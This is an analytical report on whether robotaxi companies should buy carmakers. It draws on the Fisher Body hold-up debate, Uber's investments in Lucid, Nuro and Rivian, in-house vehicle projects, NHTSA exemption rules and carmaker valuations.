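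The story that Fisher used the clause protecting it from hold-up to hold up General Motors is "factually incorrect", according to Coase (2000) in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*. General Motors bought only 40% of Fisher in 1926 because it had acquired the other 60% in 1919, as Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) also pointed out in *The Fable of Fisher Body*. Fisher did put plants near General Motors sites. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) counts eight new ones between 1922 and 1925.

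Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber found "trust rather than opportunism" in General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body before 1926. They thought General Motors wanted the remaining shares so it could coordinate production and inventories better. Susan Helper, John Paul MacDuffie and Charles Sabel suggested that the merger helped the two companies learn from each other.

Benjamin Klein, one of the three economists behind the 1978 account, has defended a narrower version of it. In *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), he argues that the contract worked well for more than five years, until a sudden jump in General Motors' demand made cheating worth more to Fisher than the relationship it put at risk. Fisher then failed to invest in a plant that General Motors wanted near its factories in Flint, Michigan. *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (Peter Klein, 2007) summarises new evidence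 that Benjamin Klein presented in 2007 about how Fisher had held up General Motors in 1922.

The critics seem to have the stronger case. If the arrangement worked well for five years from 1919, it broke down around 1924 or 1925, but the later paper dates the hold-up to 1922. Klein argued that the two accounts can be reconciled, but the claim has still narrowed from a general policy of distant, inefficient plants to a dispute about Flint. Because General Motors owned 60% of Fisher, 60 cents of every dollar that Fisher overcharged belonged to General Motors, and only 40 cents went to the other shareholders, including the Fisher brothers. That gave them a much weaker incentive to overcharge than the owners of an independent supplier would have had.

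The stake didn't give General Motors full control at first. The two sides put the shares into a voting trust that gave the Fishers and General Motors an equal say until 1924. So General Motors may have had good reasons to want the rest of the company even if nobody cheated it. A robotaxi company could have the same reasons, such as wanting to plan a factory's output week by week, but it would have to show that they were worth the price of a whole carmaker.

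The theory doesn't depend on this one case, because statistical studies of many industries have found that companies are more likely to own the suppliers of specialised inputs. There are exceptions. A. O. Smith of Milwaukee, for example, made frames for General Motors cars on very specialised equipment for decades, but General Motors never bought the company.

### Uber's stakes in Lucid, Nuro and Rivian

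Uber is investing in its suppliers, an option between signing a contract and buying them outright. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid for a stake of about 5%, making Uber the second-largest shareholder after Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, according to Capital Brief's *Uber signs multibillion-dollar deal for 20,000 robotaxis and 5% stake in Lucid*. It also agreed to invest in Nuro, which develops the driving system, and to take a seat on Nuro's board.

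The supply agreement commits Uber to "not less than 20,000" cars. Uber was to buy half of them shortly after production started and the rest within six years, according to a Lucid filing cited in Axios' *Cash cab* (2025). The car is a modified version of Lucid's $80,000 Gravity SUV, with a larger battery to reduce time spent charging. Lucid was to use part of Uber's $300 million to adapt its assembly line to Nuro's hardware, TTNews reported. This funding reduces one hold-up problem. The changes to the line are worth little without Uber's order, but Lucid has less to lose if Uber later tries to renegotiate because Uber is helping to pay for them.

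In the spring of 2026, Uber put another $200 million into Lucid, for a total of $500 million, and raised its order to at least 35,000 cars, including a midsize model that Lucid had not yet launched, according to WardsAuto. Lucid is to design the cars exclusively for Uber's robotaxi service, according to the announcement published by AZ Big Media. An affiliate of the Saudi fund invested another $550 million at the same time, so Uber's share may no longer be the original 5%.

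Uber has also committed close to $500 million to Nuro (Vimal, 2026, citing Reuters). The commitment covers a stake bought in Nuro's Series E round, a later investment, and payments that depend on Nuro reaching milestones (S&P Global, *Uber commits nearly $500 million to Nuro in robo-taxi partnership with Lucid*).

In March 2026, Uber agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion through 2031 in Rivian, an American maker of electric SUVs, pickups and vans. Uber will begin with $300 million, and the rest depends on Rivian meeting targets for its self-driving technology. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) reported that Uber or its fleet partners will buy 10,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2, a compact SUV. Rivian is developing its own driving system, so Uber would get the car and the software from one company. The service is due to start in San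 Francisco and Miami in 2028.

Fortune (2026) describes a further option to increase the fleet to 50,000 cars. The companies' own wording, in Coverager's *Uber to invest in Rivian*, is weaker, giving them "the option to negotiate" the purchase of up to 40,000 more. Unlike an option to buy, which fixes the terms in advance, this leaves the price open until Uber already depends on the car, which is when hold-up becomes possible.

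The R2 robotaxis will be available only through Uber's app, and Rivian can't supply driverless cars to competing ride-hailing companies for a set period, according to Fortune. This exclusivity gives Uber part of what it would get by owning Rivian. It also makes Rivian more dependent on Uber, since those competitors are the most obvious other customers for its robotaxis.

The Rivian deal seems to be on schedule. In October Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said he was "very confident" that the company would reach a milestone by the end of the year, which would release another $250 million (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Rivian says it’s on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end*). He expects to expand from a couple of cities to about 25 over roughly 18 months, which would be ahead of the original target of 2031. He didn't disclose the milestones, so outsiders can't tell how close Rivian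 is to a working robotaxi.

### What Uber pays for each car it secures

Dividing Uber's investments by the number of cars gives a rough price for securing supply. Uber pays for the cars separately.

| Deal | Uber's investment | Cars | Investment per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2025 terms | $300 million | 20,000 | $15,000 |
| Lucid, 2026 terms | $500 million | 35,000 | $14,300 |
| Lucid and Nuro together | About $1 billion | 35,000 | $28,600 |
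| Rivian, first payment only | $300 million | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| Rivian, all milestones met | $1.25 billion | 10,000 | $125,000 |
| Rivian, all milestones and 40,000 more cars | $1.25 billion | 50,000 | $25,000 |

The Lucid figures are the best measure of what Uber pays for access to base vehicles, because Nuro supplies the driving system separately. At about $14,300 per car, that access costs less than a fifth of the ordinary Gravity's price. The Rivian figures also cover developing a driving system. Rivian plans to sell versions of the R2 for $45,000 next year. At that price, 10,000 cars would cost $450 million, and Uber's full investment would be nearly three times that. Uber must be paying mainly for the self-driving technology and the exclusivity, and perhaps for the chance to buy many more cars later.

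All these figures somewhat overstate the cost, because Uber gets shares in return. If it could sell its Lucid shares for what it paid, securing the cars would have cost only the use of the money. If the shares lost half their value, the cost would be about $7,100 a car. Uber is exposed to such losses. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded a pre-tax loss of $476 million from changes in the value of its shareholdings, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That figure isn't broken down by company, so we can't tell from it how the Lucid or Rivian shares did.

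Uber can afford its commitments to the three companies, which would total about $2.25 billion if Rivian met every milestone. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, was $3 billion in the third quarter alone.

### The risks Uber keeps

The most serious risk is that Lucid runs out of money. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Lucid built only 2,954 cars in the third quarter, after cutting one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory. At that rate, Uber's 35,000 cars would take up Lucid's entire output for almost three years. The factory can make more, since Lucid cut production to match weak demand, but a carmaker that sells so few cars has trouble covering its fixed costs.

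Lucid (2026) reported using 30% less cash in the third quarter than in the second. The Saudi fund has also increased its loan to Lucid by $1.75 billion. With that, Lucid has enough money to operate into the fourth quarter of 2027, just past the planned launch of its midsize car, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Uber's enlarged order includes that car. If the launch slipped by six months, Lucid would need new funding before it could deliver any midsize cars, and the Saudi fund would have far more influence than Uber over whether Lucid got that funding.

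Rivian is larger and delivered 19,248 vehicles in the third quarter, so Uber's 10,000 would equal about seven weeks of deliveries. Sriram and Roy reported that Rivian still loses money on each car. The bigger uncertainty for Uber is whether Rivian's driving system will work without a driver by 2028. The milestones limit how much money Uber would lose if it isn't ready by then, but they wouldn't give Uber another source of robotaxis.

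Delay is a risk with both partners. The first Lucid robotaxis were due on Uber's network in late 2026, but the public launch has slipped to early 2027. Employees will take the first driverless rides, according to GeekRadar. The delay is short for the industry, and owning Lucid probably wouldn't have prevented it, because Nuro supplies the driving system.

A small stake also does little to prevent hold-up. If Lucid raised its price by $15,000 a car, a shareholder with 5% would have a claim on only $750 of the extra profit. Uber's protection comes mainly from having other suppliers. It had more than a dozen self-driving partners when it signed the Lucid deal, according to TTNews. The stake instead helps to keep a weak supplier in business long enough to deliver. Healthy carmakers such as Toyota and Hyundai don't need a customer's investment to stay in business, which may be why Waymo has relied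 on orders and partnerships.

Uber also takes on a risk by promising to buy cars. If robotaxis attract fewer riders than Uber expects, or if Waymo's service is better, Uber and its fleet partners will have to find a use for tens of thousands of cars. A company that owned a carmaker would have a bigger problem, because it would also have to keep the factory busy.

### Alphabet's preference for partners

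Alphabet has far more money than Uber and could buy most carmakers, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described expanding Waymo through partnerships instead. On an earnings call in April 2025, he told analysts that Alphabet could not do everything itself, and he mentioned Uber, carmakers and companies that maintain fleets as partners.

This is close to Coase's reasoning about the limits of a firm. Pichai could find the money for a car factory more easily than managers who know how to run one, and he would have to divide his attention between those managers and search, cloud computing and AI. Waymo can also move its driving system between vehicles, so it has less to fear from any one supplier. Its contract manufacturer, Magna, has owned a stake in Waymo since 2020.

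Pichai's remark on the earnings call wasn't a commitment, and executives rarely announce that they are considering a takeover. The remark is also more than a year and a half old, but Waymo's behaviour since then, including its agreement with Toyota, has been consistent with it.

### When only ownership would solve the problem

A robotaxi company should consider buying a carmaker to secure its vehicles only if all of these are true:

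1. The company has to make a large investment that suits one carmaker's vehicle, and redesigning its driving system to fit others would cost more than the hold-up it fears.
2. No other carmaker could deliver a usable vehicle before the delay did serious damage to the business.
3. A contract can't specify what the company needs. Prices, quantities and delivery dates are easy to write down. A right to keep changing the car's brakes, wiring and body, and to interrupt production of the carmaker's other models to do it, is much harder.
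4. Cheaper forms of control wouldn't be enough. Carmakers often own the specialised tools in their suppliers' factories, so that they can move them if the relationship fails. A robotaxi company could do the same, or it could take a larger stake with a veto over the decisions that matter to it.

Even then, the value of control would have to exceed the harm to the carmaker's incentives plus the cost of owning the rest of its business.

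Uber doesn't meet these conditions. If it bought Lucid, it would still depend on Nuro for the driving system, and it has other partners that can supply complete robotaxis. Waymo doesn't meet the first condition, because it has already moved its system between several vehicles. A ban on Chinese cars could bring Waymo closer to meeting the second for a year or two, but the resulting shortage would probably end before a newly bought carmaker could help.

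A future Waymo might meet all four conditions. It would have to need hundreds of thousands of cars a year, with a design that changed along with its driving system, when the carmakers able to build them preferred to keep their factories for their own robotaxis. Among today's companies, Zoox came closest when it designed a vehicle with no steering wheel around its own driving system. No carmaker sold anything like it, and Zoox decided to build it itself.

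## Building cars in-house or buying a factory

If a technology company could build its own cars quickly and at a reasonable cost, it would have little reason to take on a carmaker's brands, dealers and pensions. Google showed a small robotaxi of its own design in 2014, the same year Zoox started. Google, Apple and Baidu all tried to make a car without buying a carmaker and gave up. Zoox, Tesla and the phone maker Xiaomi are still making theirs.

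### Google, Apple and Baidu

Google's car was a two-seat pod with a top speed of 25 miles an hour and, in its first version, no steering wheel or pedals. Roush, an engineering company near Detroit, assembled it. Google planned to build at least 100 but made about 50. It never published the car's cost, but according to documents from a later lawsuit, it spent about $1.1 billion on the whole self-driving project from 2009 to 2015.

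The low speed kept the pod in a legal class that has to meet very few American safety standards, but it also kept the pod off most main roads, a serious defect in a taxi. A faster version would have had to meet the full set of standards, and in February 2016 NHTSA told Google that the agency couldn't remove the requirement for a foot-operated brake just by reinterpreting the rule. Three months later Google ordered 100 Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which Chrysler had built by December. In seven months Google got about twice as many vehicles as its own programme had produced in two and a half years, and the minivans could drive on motorways. Waymo retired the pods in 2017.

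Apple began work on a car in 2014 and reportedly spent more than $10 billion on it over ten years. About 2,000 people were working on the project when Apple ended it in February 2024, without having made any cars for sale. Early designs had no steering wheel, because Apple hoped for a car that could drive itself anywhere. When the driving system fell short, Apple scaled the plan back to an electric car with driver assistance, priced at around $100,000 and due in 2028. Many companies already sold similar cars, at much thinner margins than Apple earns on an iPhone.

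Apple wanted a carmaker to build its car, as Foxconn assembles iPhones, rather than run a factory itself. Hyundai confirmed early talks in January 2021, but a month later it told investors that it wasn't in talks with Apple about a self-driving car. Established carmakers had little interest in anonymously assembling cars for a new competitor. A company that wants its own brand on the car may therefore find that no good manufacturer will build it, which is a better argument for buying a carmaker than anything in Waymo's experience. Apple could have afforded one, but Elon Musk says its chief executive refused to meet him to discuss Apple buying Tesla. A factory wouldn't have fixed Apple's driving system, though, and without a working system Apple had nothing distinctive to sell.

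Baidu did get cars to customers, but it gave up control to do so. In January 2021 it set up a company called Jidu with the carmaker Geely, taking 55% of the shares. Jidu talked of investing 50 billion yuan, then about $7.7 billion, over five years. Baidu contributed software and Geely had the factories, but China licenses its car manufacturers and Jidu had no licence of its own. To get the car on sale, the partners moved it in 2023 to a new brand, Jiyue, in which Geely held 65%.

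Jiyue sold roughly 14,000 cars in the first eleven months of 2024, while a price war was hurting much larger companies. It ran short of money that December, after Baidu reportedly decided against investing another 3 billion yuan, and the business collapsed. Baidu's robotaxi service survived because it didn't depend on Jiyue. Another Chinese carmaker, Jiangling, makes Baidu's purpose-built robotaxi, the RT6.

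### How Xiaomi became a carmaker

Xiaomi entered the same market two months after Baidu and did far better. In March 2021 it said it would invest $10 billion in electric cars over ten years. It built a factory in Beijing for 150,000 cars a year, hired experienced people from the car industry, and delivered its first model, the SU7 saloon, three years after the announcement. Developing that model took about 3,400 engineers and more than 10 billion yuan, or $1.4 billion. Xiaomi delivered about 137,000 cars in 2024 and more than 410,000 in 2025, and set a target of 550,000 for 2026.

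The division that includes the cars lost 6.2 billion yuan in 2024, or about $6,300 for each car delivered. It made its first quarterly profit in the third quarter of 2025, four and a half years after the announcement.

Xiaomi had several advantages over Baidu. Millions of people already owned its phones and appliances, it could sell cars in its own shops, and its founder, Lei Jun, treated the project as the company's main bet. It got round the licensing problem by first listing the SU7 under the licence of BAIC, a state-owned carmaker. It could also buy batteries, motors and castings from the suppliers that serve China's other electric carmakers. An American company would find fewer such suppliers at home, and tariffs would add to the cost of Chinese parts.

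Xiaomi is the best evidence that a rich technology company can become a carmaker without buying one, but it did so by selling hundreds of thousands of cars to the public. Waymo might need 13,600 cars in 2027, which Xiaomi's first factory could have built in about a month. A robotaxi company that copied Xiaomi would also have to sell cars to private buyers, or leave most of the factory idle.

### Zoox's small fleet

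Zoox has the opposite problem, because its vehicle suits only taxi operators. It seats four passengers in two facing rows, can drive in either direction, and has a top speed of 75 miles an hour. Amazon paid $1.2 billion for Zoox and has funded it since 2020, so the vehicle has cost more than the purchase price, but Amazon doesn't publish Zoox's costs.

Zoox opened a factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025 and planned to make more than 10,000 vehicles a year there. A year later, its whole fleet was only 105 vehicles, all of which it recalled this July because the software might miss heavy smoke near emergencies, Claims Journal reported.

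The factory probably wasn't the reason the fleet stayed so small. Zoox couldn't charge for rides until this summer, so each extra vehicle would have added to its losses. It was also preparing a replacement, and in June it introduced a new version intended for large-scale production, according to *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* (Moon, 2026).

Zoox's service has grown since then. It was due to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August (Vimal, 2026). By mid-November it had driven more than 3 million miles and carried nearly a million passengers in four markets (Focal News, *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District*, 2026). Later that month it began offering rides to employees in Santa Monica and planned to open a public waitlist later (Hall, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, 2026). Waymo, which uses other companies'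 cars, was already giving a million rides every two and a half weeks at the start of this year.

### Permission to leave out the steering wheel

Zoox's vehicle doesn't meet some American safety standards, but that doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. The brake standard, for instance, requires a pedal. In August 2025 Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt it from parts of eight standards, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The standards cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, protection from interior impacts, window glass and protection in a crash.

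To get an exemption on these grounds, a manufacturer has to persuade NHTSA that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and that the exemption is in the public interest. A regulation known as Part 555 sets out the procedure. A manufacturer can sell or deploy no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, for two or three years, according to *The On-Ramp*, published by the law firm Venable.

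NHTSA took a little over eleven months to decide on Zoox's exemption request, which was quick by past standards. General Motors and Cruise applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a similar vehicle, and had no decision when General Motors stopped the project more than two years later. Zoox's exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, according to the Federal Register notice (2026).

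Under the exemption, Zoox can't sell the vehicles to the public, its remote operators must work in the United States, and it must publish maps of where it operates, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can expand as the driving system improves, according to its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. The agency can withdraw the exemption if it finds serious safety problems.

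Companies can get an easier kind of exemption for research and demonstrations, but it doesn't allow them to charge for rides, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Until 2025, only imported vehicles were eligible, and NHTSA exempted 347 imported vehicles between 2016 and 2024. Zoox received the first of these exemptions for an American-built vehicle.

*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists several changes NHTSA made this year. The agency can now extend a commercial exemption to vehicles made before the exemption took effect, so a manufacturer doesn't have to scrap its early fleet. It has also simplified the application process. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year remains, because Congress set it by statute and NHTSA can't raise it.

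Congress has considered raising the cap before. A House bill in 2017 would have lifted it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed its own version. This year's SELF DRIVE Act would let developers remove manual controls under a new federal framework. Venable reported that members wanted more work on the text when Representative Bob Latta offered it as a committee amendment in May. Covington describes another bill that would give NHTSA one year to decide each application.

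The cap may matter less if NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards, because the agency expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. It has proposed dropping the requirements for wipers, defrosters and gear displays in vehicles without manual controls. On June 26 it proposed doing the same for hand- or foot-operated brake controls, while keeping the rules on stopping distance. But for some standards, including the one on crash protection, it has only announced plans, so the rewrite could take years.

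The current cap of 2,500 vehicles a year is a quarter of the planned capacity of Zoox's factory and about a fifth of what Waymo needs in 2027. Waymo avoids the cap by keeping the steering wheel in its cars. Buying a carmaker wouldn't help a company avoid it, because the cap applies to Ford as well as Zoox.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of asking for an exemption. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. It estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and is examining how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

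The brake pedal is an obvious difficulty, as it was for Google ten years ago. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Among other things, it asked how a car without pedals could satisfy a rule that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla replied by the October 30 deadline and marked the entire response confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

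Zoox tried the same approach. It certified its own vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA investigated for more than two years. The dispute ended in 2025 when Zoox accepted a demonstration exemption and agreed to remove or cover any claims that the vehicle complied, Just Auto reported. If Tesla's case ended in a commercial exemption, the cap of 2,500 vehicles would be a much bigger problem for Tesla than for Zoox. Tesla has installed capacity in Texas for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on its third-quarter results. The cap would let Tesla use about 2% of that capacity.

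Tesla may be hoping that the rules change before the investigation ends. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards stay in force until NHTSA finishes rewriting them. The agency wants driverless cars to succeed, so an outright ban seems unlikely. A year or two under the cap, or a forced pause, seems more plausible.

Tesla is still producing far below its capacity. It made 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, of which only 7,004 were models other than the Model 3 and Model Y (Tesla, 2026). Those 7,004 include Cybertrucks, so if Tesla also counts the Cybercab there, it made considerably fewer than 7,000 Cybercabs.

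Tesla is nevertheless preparing for many more. It will stop making the Cybertruck in Texas by mid-2027 to make room for the Cybercab (Revell, 2026, *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year*). It also hopes to deliver a few Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year. However, it doesn't expect to offer customers driverless software until mid-2027 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

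The Cybertruck decision is the clearest example so far of what a robotaxi business gains from having a carmaker in the same company. An outside customer could hardly persuade Ford to end a pickup to free up factory space. Musk has also said that the Cybercab will cost less than $30,000, which would make it cheaper than the base vehicle alone for Waymo's Ojai, but nobody outside Tesla can check that yet. Tesla doesn't publish a budget for the Cybercab. Its total research and development spending, which also covers robots, chips and software, reached $2.76 billion in the third quarter, nearly four times its operating profit.

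### Buying an empty plant

Tesla began mass production by buying a closed factory. General Motors and Toyota had run the plant in Fremont, California, together since 1984, but General Motors pulled out during its bankruptcy and Toyota closed the plant in April 2010. Tesla agreed to buy it a month later for $42 million and paid extra for some of the used equipment. The plant had been able to make about 500,000 vehicles a year.

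Rivian paid even less, buying a former Mitsubishi plant in Normal, Illinois, for $16 million in January 2017. Mitsubishi could make about 240,000 cars a year there before it left in 2015.

Foxconn paid more for a plant and got less out of it. General Motors sold its factory in Lordstown, Ohio, to a start-up called Lordstown Motors for $20 million in 2019, and Foxconn bought it for $230 million in 2022. Foxconn knew a great deal about manufacturing but had no car of its own that Americans wanted to buy. It wanted to build electric cars for other companies. Lordstown Motors made a few dozen pickups and went bankrupt in 2023. Fisker, another start-up that had planned to use the plant, went bankrupt in 2024. Foxconn sold the site and its equipment for $375 million in 2025. The Japanese investor SoftBank turned out to be behind the purchase and wanted the plant for making AI data-centre equipment.

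The table compares these prices per car with those of two whole carmakers, bought in the same years as the Fremont and Normal deals. It divides each factory's price by its capacity and each carmaker's price by its annual sales, because a carmaker's capacity is harder to establish. This makes the carmakers look somewhat more expensive than they were. Lordstown's capacity is a rough figure.

| Purchase | Year | Price | Cars a year | Price per yearly car |
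|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont plant, by Tesla | 2010 | $42 million | 500,000 | $84 |
| Normal plant, by Rivian | 2017 | $16 million | 240,000 | $67 |
| Lordstown plant, by Foxconn | 2022 | $230 million | 300,000 | $767 |
| Volvo Cars, by Geely | 2010 | $1.5 billion | 335,000 | $4,500 |
| Opel and Vauxhall, by PSA | 2017 | $1.4 billion | 1.2 million | $1,150 |

Volvo cost about 50 times as much per car as the Fremont factory, and Opel about 17 times as much as the factory in Normal. Both carmakers were losing money when they were sold, and financially healthier ones cost more. A new factory costs more than any of these four purchases. Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia cost about $7.6 billion, including battery production, or roughly $25,000 per car of its original yearly capacity.

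The empty plants were cheap because they lacked nearly everything needed to make a car. A buyer gets a building, a paint shop, permits, power and perhaps some presses and robots, but no car design, supplier contracts or engineers who know how to certify a car. It also needs new dies to stamp the body panels of a new model, because each set fits only one model. Toyota had trained about 4,700 people at Fremont, but they had lost their jobs before Tesla arrived.

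Tesla delivered its first Model S from Fremont in June 2012, only two years after buying the plant, because it had been designing the car since about 2008. It took more than a decade to make as many cars a year there as General Motors and Toyota had at their peak. Rivian needed more than four and a half years after buying its factory to deliver its first pickup, and it made only 1,015 vehicles by the end of 2021. In 2022 it made 24,337 and lost $6.8 billion, or about $19 million a day, which is more than the $16 million it had paid for the factory.

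A company that buys an empty plant can hire a contractor to provide some of what the plant lacks. Magna, for example, engineers and builds whole cars for other companies. But a company that pays a contractor to design its car might as well have the contractor build it too, unless it needs more cars than the contractor can make.

### When making a car would pay

Whether a robotaxi company should make its own car depends mostly on how many it will need before the design is out of date. If developing the car costs F and the company makes Q of them, each car has to be cheaper or better than one it could buy by at least F/Q to justify developing it.

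Xiaomi's $1.4 billion is a reasonable low estimate for F, since engineers cost more in America. If Waymo bought 13,600 cars a year for five years, Q would be 68,000 and the development cost would be about $20,600 a car. That is more than half of what Zeekr charges for a complete Ojai, and it doesn't include parts or a factory. With a fleet of one million, which needs 200,000 replacements a year, the development cost would fall to $1,400 a car.

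If Waymo saved $5,000 a vehicle by making its own cars instead of ordering them, it would have to make 280,000 to recover the development cost, or 56,000 a year for five years. Waymo's plan for 2027 is about a quarter of that annual number. The threshold would be lower if a purpose-built vehicle also earned more, for instance by lasting longer or breaking down less, but no one has published enough data from Zoox or Tesla to estimate this effect.

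Buying a carmaker could save a company two or three years over starting from nothing, but an in-house project is much easier to stop. When they ended their car projects, Google put its pods in museums and Apple moved many of its car engineers to AI. If either had bought a carmaker, it would still have had factories to keep busy and millions of owners expecting repairs. A company that isn't sure what kind of vehicle its driving system needs would therefore do better to develop one itself than to buy a carmaker, provided it can get enough ordinary cars to run its service in the meantime.

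## What a carmaker would cost and what the purchase would have to earn

Alphabet has been able to afford a carmaker for more than ten years. In December 2015, amid rumours of a partnership between Google and Ford, Brad Templeton (2015) wrote in *Rumoured Google-Ford deal, low-end robocars, Tesla backslide and other news* that Google "could buy Ford with cash it has on hand". Templeton, an engineer who had advised Google's car project, added a smiley, but Alphabet did have about $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of that year, and Ford's shares were worth about $56 billion.

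Less than two years later, in May 2017, Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that Waymo, Google's self-driving unit, could be worth $70 billion, compared with $44 billion for General Motors and $35 billion for Ford (Shen, 2017, *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival*). They assumed Waymo would have about three million cars by 2030, each driving 65,000 miles a year.

Waymo has far fewer than three million cars, but investors now value it at well over $70 billion. In February 2026 they valued it at $126 billion, including the $16 billion they were investing (Bloomberg, *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*, 2026). Five years earlier, analysts had estimated its value at about $30 billion (Liedtke, *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo is now negotiating an employee share sale that could raise its valuation to $140 billion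 (Fóri, *Alphabet*, 2026).

On paper, Waymo is worth $126 billion, more than the shares of General Motors and Ford combined, which are worth about $121 billion. But Waymo couldn't pay for them itself. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Alphabet would have to provide the cash or shares for the purchase, and its shareholders would ask what they were getting in return.

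### What carmakers are worth today

The values in this table are for November 2026 and come from Multiples.vc (2026), a financial data service. The profits and losses cover different periods.

| Carmaker | Value of its shares | Enterprise value | Recent net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $72 billion | $175 billion | $3.3 billion profit, third quarter of 2026 |
| Ford | $49 billion | $181 billion | $2.0 billion profit, third quarter of 2026 |
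| Rivian | $18 billion | $18 billion | About $3.6 billion loss, 2025 |
| Stellantis | $15 billion | $50 billion | Loss of more than €20 billion, 2025 |
| Nissan | $5.7 billion | $52 billion | About $4.5 billion loss, year to March 2025 |
| Lucid | $1 billion | $8.1 billion | Loss of more than $2 billion, 2025 |

General Motors is in the best shape of the six. It expects to earn between $14.5 billion and $15.5 billion in 2026 before interest, tax and one-off items, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *General Motors Q3 2026* (2026). Whiston's *Ford Earnings* (2026) reports that Ford expects at least $10.5 billion on the same measure and roughly the same in 2027.

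These share values can change quickly. In the middle of the year, AlphaSense's *Largest Automakers by Market Cap in 2026* (2026) put Ford at $53.6 billion, almost $5 billion more than in November. Lucid has fallen much further in percentage terms, from roughly $6 billion at the price Uber agreed to pay in July 2025 to $1 billion now.

A carmaker's price depends little on how many cars it makes. Nissan sold 3.3 million vehicles in its last financial year, and buying all its shares would cost about $1,700 for each of them, not much more than PSA paid per vehicle for Opel. Rivian delivered about 42,000 vehicles in 2025, and its shares would cost about $430,000 for each. Investors in Rivian are paying for cars and software that it hasn't sold yet. A technology company that mainly wanted factories would get far more of them for its money from Nissan.

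### Why enterprise value can mislead

Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. It is meant to measure the full cost of buying a business, since the buyer takes on the debt and gets the cash. It works well for most industries, but for carmakers it can be off by more than $100 billion.

Ford's enterprise value is $132 billion more than the value of its shares, mostly because of Ford Credit, its captive finance arm (a carmaker's own lender). Ford Credit lends to people who buy Fords, leases cars to others, and finances the cars on dealers' forecourts. It borrows nearly all the money it lends. In 2025 Ford paid $6.7 billion in interest on Ford Credit's debt and $1.3 billion on its other debt, according to *DEBT AND COMMITMENTS*, a note to its accounts.

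Ford's customers and dealers owe money to Ford Credit. Ford Credit (2026) reported $3.5 billion in financing revenue for the first quarter of the year, about twice the $1.7 billion it paid in interest. The usual formula for enterprise value includes Ford Credit's debt but leaves out the loans and leased cars that will repay it.

Excluding Ford Credit, its finance arm, Ford had $17.8 billion in long-term debt and $26.8 billion in cash in September 2025, according to Zacks. Subtracting that $9 billion of net cash from Ford's market value today gives an enterprise value of about $40 billion instead of $181 billion. Shen's 2017 figure of $35 billion for Ford must also have excluded the finance arm.

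A buyer can't ignore the finance arm, though, because a technology company with hardly any debt would in effect be taking on a fair-sized bank. Ford Credit has to keep borrowing to replace debts that fall due. In a recession, more of its customers stop paying and cars returned from leases sell for less. It set aside $172 million for bad loans in the first quarter, up from $140 million a year earlier. GMAC, formerly General Motors' finance arm, needed about $17 billion from the American government in the financial crisis.

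Lucid has no such lender, so a buyer would have to repay or renegotiate most of the $7 billion difference between its two values. Subaru's shares are worth $12 billion, but its enterprise value is only $2.9 billion because it holds so much cash. A buyer would therefore get back about three-quarters of the purchase price if it was willing to run the carmaker with little money in reserve.

### What the purchase has to earn

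Shareholders rarely give up control at the market price. *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford, 2001) found that in American takeovers from 1973 to 1998, the target's shareholders gained about 24% on average between 20 days before the announcement and the completion of the deal. Buyers of large companies often budget for a control premium of around 30%.

Suppose a carmaker's shares are worth $60 billion, between the market values of Ford and General Motors, and a technology company buys them at a 30% premium, for $78 billion. If $60 billion was a fair price for the carmaker's future profits, the buyer has overpaid by $18 billion. It can recover that only through synergies, which are gains the two companies could not make separately.

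The most obvious synergy is that a robotaxi company that owns its carmaker no longer pays a supplier's profit margin on its cars. If it needs 50,000 cars a year at $40,000 each, and the margin is 7%, it saves $2,800 a car, or $140 million a year.

To compare a yearly saving with a price paid today, we divide the saving by the return that the buyer's investors require. If they require 8%, saving $140 million a year forever is worth $140 million / 0.08, or $1.75 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $18 billion premium.

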